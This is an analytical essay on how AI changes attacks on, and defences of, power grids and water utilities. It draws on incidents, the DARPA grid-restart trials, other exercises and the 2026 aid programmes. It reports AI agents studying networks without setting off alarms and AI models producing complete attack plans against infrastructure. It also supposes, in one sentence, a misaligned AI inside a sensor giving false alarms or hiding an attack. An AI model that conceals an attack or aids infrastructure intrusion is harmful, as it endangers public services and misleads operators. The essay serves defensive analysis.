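An attacker without explosives has to get past a utility's defences and then stop its staff from restoring service. AI weakens the defences that work by slowing attackers down or keeping information from them. It has much less effect on defences that software cannot reach, such as a full water tower or an engineer at a substation.

### Defences that rely on an attacker's time or ignorance

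Keeping controllers off the public internet costs little, and the July 2026 attacks on American water systems show what can happen when controllers are exposed. The attacks this defence prevents are hard to count because nobody reports them. It is also hard to know what is connected. CISA warned that even utilities with mature security should check, because staff or contractors may have installed undocumented connections that routine scans miss. AI can speed up the search for exposed controllers, but an outside attacker can't log in to a controller that has no connection.

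Segmentation has a weaker record. Intruders got from office networks to the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies, and in Poland intruders reached a heating plant through a link that should not have existed. Natanz had no internet connection, but an insider carried Stuxnet in. Segmentation has mostly delayed attackers, from months for Sandworm to about 16 minutes for the AI models in Booz Allen's small laboratory. It also gives a company less reason to shut down after a break-in the way Colonial did.

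Detection helps only if a person or program acts on it. Staff at the Ukrainian companies failed to act on signs of intrusion before the 2015 blackout, while in 2022 a day's warning was enough to stop an attack. At the larger Polish heating plant, security software blocked the wiper without waiting for a person. Automatic blocking will probably matter more as attacks get faster. Stealth is also a concern. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin says in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) that AI agents can already study a network without necessarily setting off alarms.

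Utilities have also benefited from attackers' ignorance of rare equipment, but Harry Thomas of Frenos told Alspach that the industry can no longer rely on that. In Frenos' tests, three of ten AI models produced a complete attack plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos counted among the most advanced did so in only 18 to 32 per cent, so the ability is not yet universal. Frenos also gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would have to find, so a utility still gains something by keeping the details of its sites private.

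### Defences that rely on equipment and people

Safety systems and grid protection have preserved machinery well, though often by interrupting service. The attackers behind Triton controlled the safety system at Petro Rabigh, but it still shut the plant down safely when their software failed. In Spain and Portugal, grid protection disconnected the whole mainland but left most of the equipment intact. AI could weaken this defence where the safety system is a computer, because better code might have kept Triton hidden. A spring-loaded relief valve avoids this risk because it opens mechanically when pressure gets too high and has no software to alter.

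Manual operation has the best record. It ended the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, and it kept Plymouth's water and sewage moving. It can also shut an intruder out. Most circuit breakers stop accepting remote commands when a technician on site sets them to local control (T&D World, *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery*, 2020), so an AI's skill with computers would not help it operate them.

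Local storage gives staff time to reach the equipment. Braham's water tower kept the town supplied while its plant was down, whereas Clayton County lost pressure when one pump station failed. The time available depends on how full the tank is. A tower that holds two days' water when full has only 12 hours' worth left if staff let it drop to a quarter before refilling it. Keeping towers fuller gives staff more time, but water that stands too long loses quality.

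Spares help utilities recover when an attack destroys equipment or software. For controllers, the most useful spare is often a clean copy of the program. Staff in Braham and at the smaller Polish heating plant restored their systems from backups, which CISA advises every utility to keep. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers ruined devices that the companies could not quickly replace, and automation was out for almost a year.

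Large transformers are the most serious gap in the defences. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more. Some utilities share spares, but a transformer designed for one site may not suit another, and moving one that weighs hundreds of tonnes takes planning. No cyberattack is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer, so protection has held so far. If protection failed at many sites at once, the shortage of replacements could extend an outage from hours to months.

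### Fewer people and more remote sites

Manual operation depends on people who know how to do it, and many of those who had run Colonial's pipeline by hand had retired by 2021. Automating a site may save a utility money every year until it needs to send someone there, and the remaining staff get less practice at running it manually.

Distance adds to the problem. If a company has 40 unstaffed sites and four crews, and each visit takes two hours including travel, the crews need 20 hours to visit every site once. Running equipment by hand continuously takes far more people. If Plymouth had needed someone at each of its 16 affected sites around the clock, it would have had to fill 48 eight-hour shifts a day. It managed because its crews mostly had to check the sites rather than stay at them.

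An attack on many places at once would also strain the help utilities give each other. After a storm, crews come from regions the storm missed, but an attacker can choose to hit every nearby region. AI makes it easier to work on many targets in parallel. This is the main way AI weakens manual operation as a defence, and it matters most for small towns.

### Trials of a grid restart under attack

The Iberian restart took less than 16 hours, with power available from neighbours and nobody interfering. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, tested how a restart would go with an attacker still inside the network. Its *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven trials from 2017 to October 2020. The researchers built small substations from commonly used equipment and connected them with live power lines on Plum Island,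 off New York. While a hostile team attacked their systems, engineers from utilities had to start a generator, pass power from one substation to the next and supply a building designated critical.

The best-documented trial ran for seven days in November 2018 and involved more than 100 people. In the scenario, parts of the American grid had been down for a month and the backup batteries at power stations and substations were flat (Sobczak, 2018, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*). The engineers responsible for the critical building first restored its power by switching equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done in 2015. By the sixth day, two utilities were supplying it together. The hostile team then knocked one out, and the engineers had to route power from the other. They succeeded by the end of the seventh day (Defense One, 2018, *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case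 Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid*).

This success says little about the odds in a real attack. The hostile team had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise and made them harder whenever the defenders did well, so a narrow win was almost built into the design. The problems that came up are more informative:

- Researchers spent a whole day chasing an attack that turned out to be an ordinary irregularity in the grid.
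- Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect which lines were live.
- The new tools often needed the specialists who had built them. They were an hour or two away by ferry, but in a national blackout a utility might wait days for one.

By the final trial, staff from utilities and the National Guard could run the tools themselves, which makes the shortage of specialists less of an obstacle. DARPA also listed unsolved problems. Engineers had no good way to see what was happening inside an infected device. If they lost their control software, they might spend days or weeks building a model of the grid from incomplete data before they could restore it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a prototype that built such a model in minutes on a laptop.

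The trials suggest that engineers can restart a grid that is under attack, but slowly and with a lot of help. They also suggest that continued interference would lengthen an outage, because cleaned equipment could be infected again as soon as engineers reconnected it. It is unclear how far these results apply to a whole country's grid, which has thousands of substations to check but also more places from which to start.

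The US energy department has continued the trials under the name Liberty Eclipse. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes a five-day round with more than 300 people and three defending teams, who faced attacks ranging from clumsy to stealthy. Because the event is for training rather than competition, it prepares staff better but does not score the defences.

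### GridEx and Locked Shields

Larger exercises mostly test how people make decisions. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, runs GridEx every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. For two days they practised their emergency plans against an imagined attack that combined hacking with physical damage, and a discussion exercise followed on the third day.

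NERC published the results in March 2026 as recommendations and observations. It wanted better communication between the regional coordinators and the council that represents the electricity industry, and asked military bases to work out with utilities how much reliable power they need. Participants also asked governments for clearer rules on drones, according to Utility Dive. Such findings are useful, since failed telephone systems slowed the Iberian restart. But a paper exercise cannot show whether a generator would start or a crew would arrive in time.

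Locked Shields, the annual NATO exercise for which SANS built a physical power system, came closer to that in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes how a wrong decision by any of the 16 defending teams could slow a turbine or open a breaker. The top three were joint teams from France and Sweden, from Latvia and Singapore, and from Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, according to Fixed Intel. Even the best team may have lost power for much of the exercise, since the ranking only compares teams with each other.

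In all these exercises, the participants know that an attack is coming. On Plum Island, this led them to mistake a fault for an attack. Staff at Petro Rabigh and at the smaller Polish heating plant instead took attacks for faults, a mistake that is more likely on an ordinary working day and that an announced exercise can't reproduce.

### Mandatory standards for power and voluntary ones for water

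American power and water utilities work under very different cybersecurity rules. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for the bulk power grid, which consists of large power stations and high-voltage lines. Those standards have covered cybersecurity since 2008, and companies that break them can be fined. Larger water utilities have to assess their own risks, but no federal standard sets how secure they must be. In 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction later that year after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

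The record is consistent with the view that mandatory standards work. Attackers disrupted water systems in several states in July 2026, while no cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a large blackout on the American bulk grid. Robert Lee's doubts that many water utilities would ever remove Volt Typhoon also fit this view.

It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the rules. The companies that run high-voltage grids are much larger and richer than most water utilities, and would probably have better security even without them. The July attackers also attacked whatever they could reach. Littleton's small utility supplies electricity as well as water, yet it too had Volt Typhoon in its network for months, which suggests that size matters at least as much as industry. A fairer test would compare similar utilities just above and just below the size at which the rules start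 to apply, but nobody seems to have published one.

Rules also do little to protect the sites they don't cover, such as many of Poland's wind and solar farms and some of Britain's small generators. Even if mandatory standards covered every American water system, a town with two operators would still need money and outside help to comply.

### AI for defence, and the slow repair of industrial equipment

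Defenders have tried AI on live grid equipment for years. In DARPA's trials, one sensor used machine learning to detect unauthorised software from the faint radio signals that controllers give off. It was neither rugged nor reliable at first, but by the last trial it was warning the teams of possible attacks. An intruder who can falsify what an operator's screen shows would find it much harder to falsify those signals. Because this kind of sensor needs no login to the controller, a misaligned AI inside it could raise false alarms or fail to report an attack, but could not open a breaker.

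Newer models may help defend rare equipment too. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that AI agents could tailor protection to a system even if only 12 of them exist, work that used to be too expensive to be worthwhile. He added that people still have to decide whom to trust and who is responsible when a security measure interrupts a physical process. His company sells security services, but his argument is plausible because the same fall in cost has helped attackers.

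The main objection to relying on AI is that finding a flaw does not repair it. Operators often cannot take industrial systems offline to install a fix, so known flaws may stay unfixed for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Testing is also a problem, because a faulty fix can stop a plant just as an attack can.

Suppose a plant can install fixes only during one maintenance stop a year, and researchers find four flaws a year in its equipment. Each flaw goes unfixed for six months on average, so the plant has about two known, unfixed flaws at any time. If AI raises the rate of discovery to 40 a year, the plant has about 20. These flaws existed before researchers found them, but attackers with similar models can find them too, and a published fix can help attackers identify the flaw it repairs. Faster discovery therefore helps only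 if the plant can also install fixes sooner or block access to the flaws until it does.

Anthropic (2026) accepts much of this. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to its strongest models to look for software flaws. The organisations found many, but Anthropic says the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

The objection is strong against finding more flaws as a way to protect utilities, but weaker against defence in general. Many of the attacks on water systems and wind farms succeeded because of exposed equipment and poor passwords, which owners can often fix without waiting for a manufacturer or stopping the plant. Fast discovery and slow repair will matter more once utilities have fixed these basic problems and attackers need flaws in the equipment itself.

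### The aid programmes of 2026

After the July water attacks, the White House, Anthropic and a group of three security organisations each announced a programme to help utilities. All three programmes are recent, and their announcements contain more promises than results.

| Programme | Announced | What it offers | Known delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 (White House and Texas) | 31 August | Free AI tools, security tests and help with repairs for Texas water utilities | A six-month pilot, with no published results |
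| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic) | 8 October | AI models, engineers and threat research for 11 partner companies | Several partners already use Claude to fix flaws, but there is no count of utilities helped |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation (Accenture, Dragos and SANS) | 20 October | Free monitoring tools, installation and training for up to 500 utilities | No published results |

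Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and over 3,000 wastewater plants, according to *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (Texas Cyber Command, 2026). Under the Project Watershed 250 pilot, the agency promises assessments and "hands-on remediation support", and private companies are contributing expertise (Abdullahi, 2026, *Project Watershed 250 Tests Texas Water Cyber Defenses*). The pilot is meant to inform a possible national programme (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). But the approach was extended to South Carolina hospitals on 27 October, according to *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That was only two months after the launch, too early for the Texas results to have justified the extension.

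Anthropic's programme reaches utilities indirectly, through consultancies, equipment makers and security companies that already work for them. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear who will pay for the computing or how the partners will test fixes without disrupting service. The company says that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Anthropic has more to report from a similar programme for state and local governments, which started in June. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has since given models and technical support to more than half of US states, but this does not show whether their security has improved.

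The foundation has the clearest target. According to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026), it is open to water, electricity and gas utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Its founders, Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute, say that covers 97 per cent of these utilities, and describe the $10 million as initial funding and services. Divided among 500 utilities, it would give each $20,000, which could pay for some monitoring and training but not for another operator. Even if all 500 were water systems, they would be only about one in 300 US water systems.

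The programmes mostly strengthen detection and basic security, which many small utilities lack and which would have helped in July. None of the three announcements includes more operators, larger water tanks or spare transformers. Those cost more and take longer to provide, but a more capable AI would find them the hardest defences to overcome.
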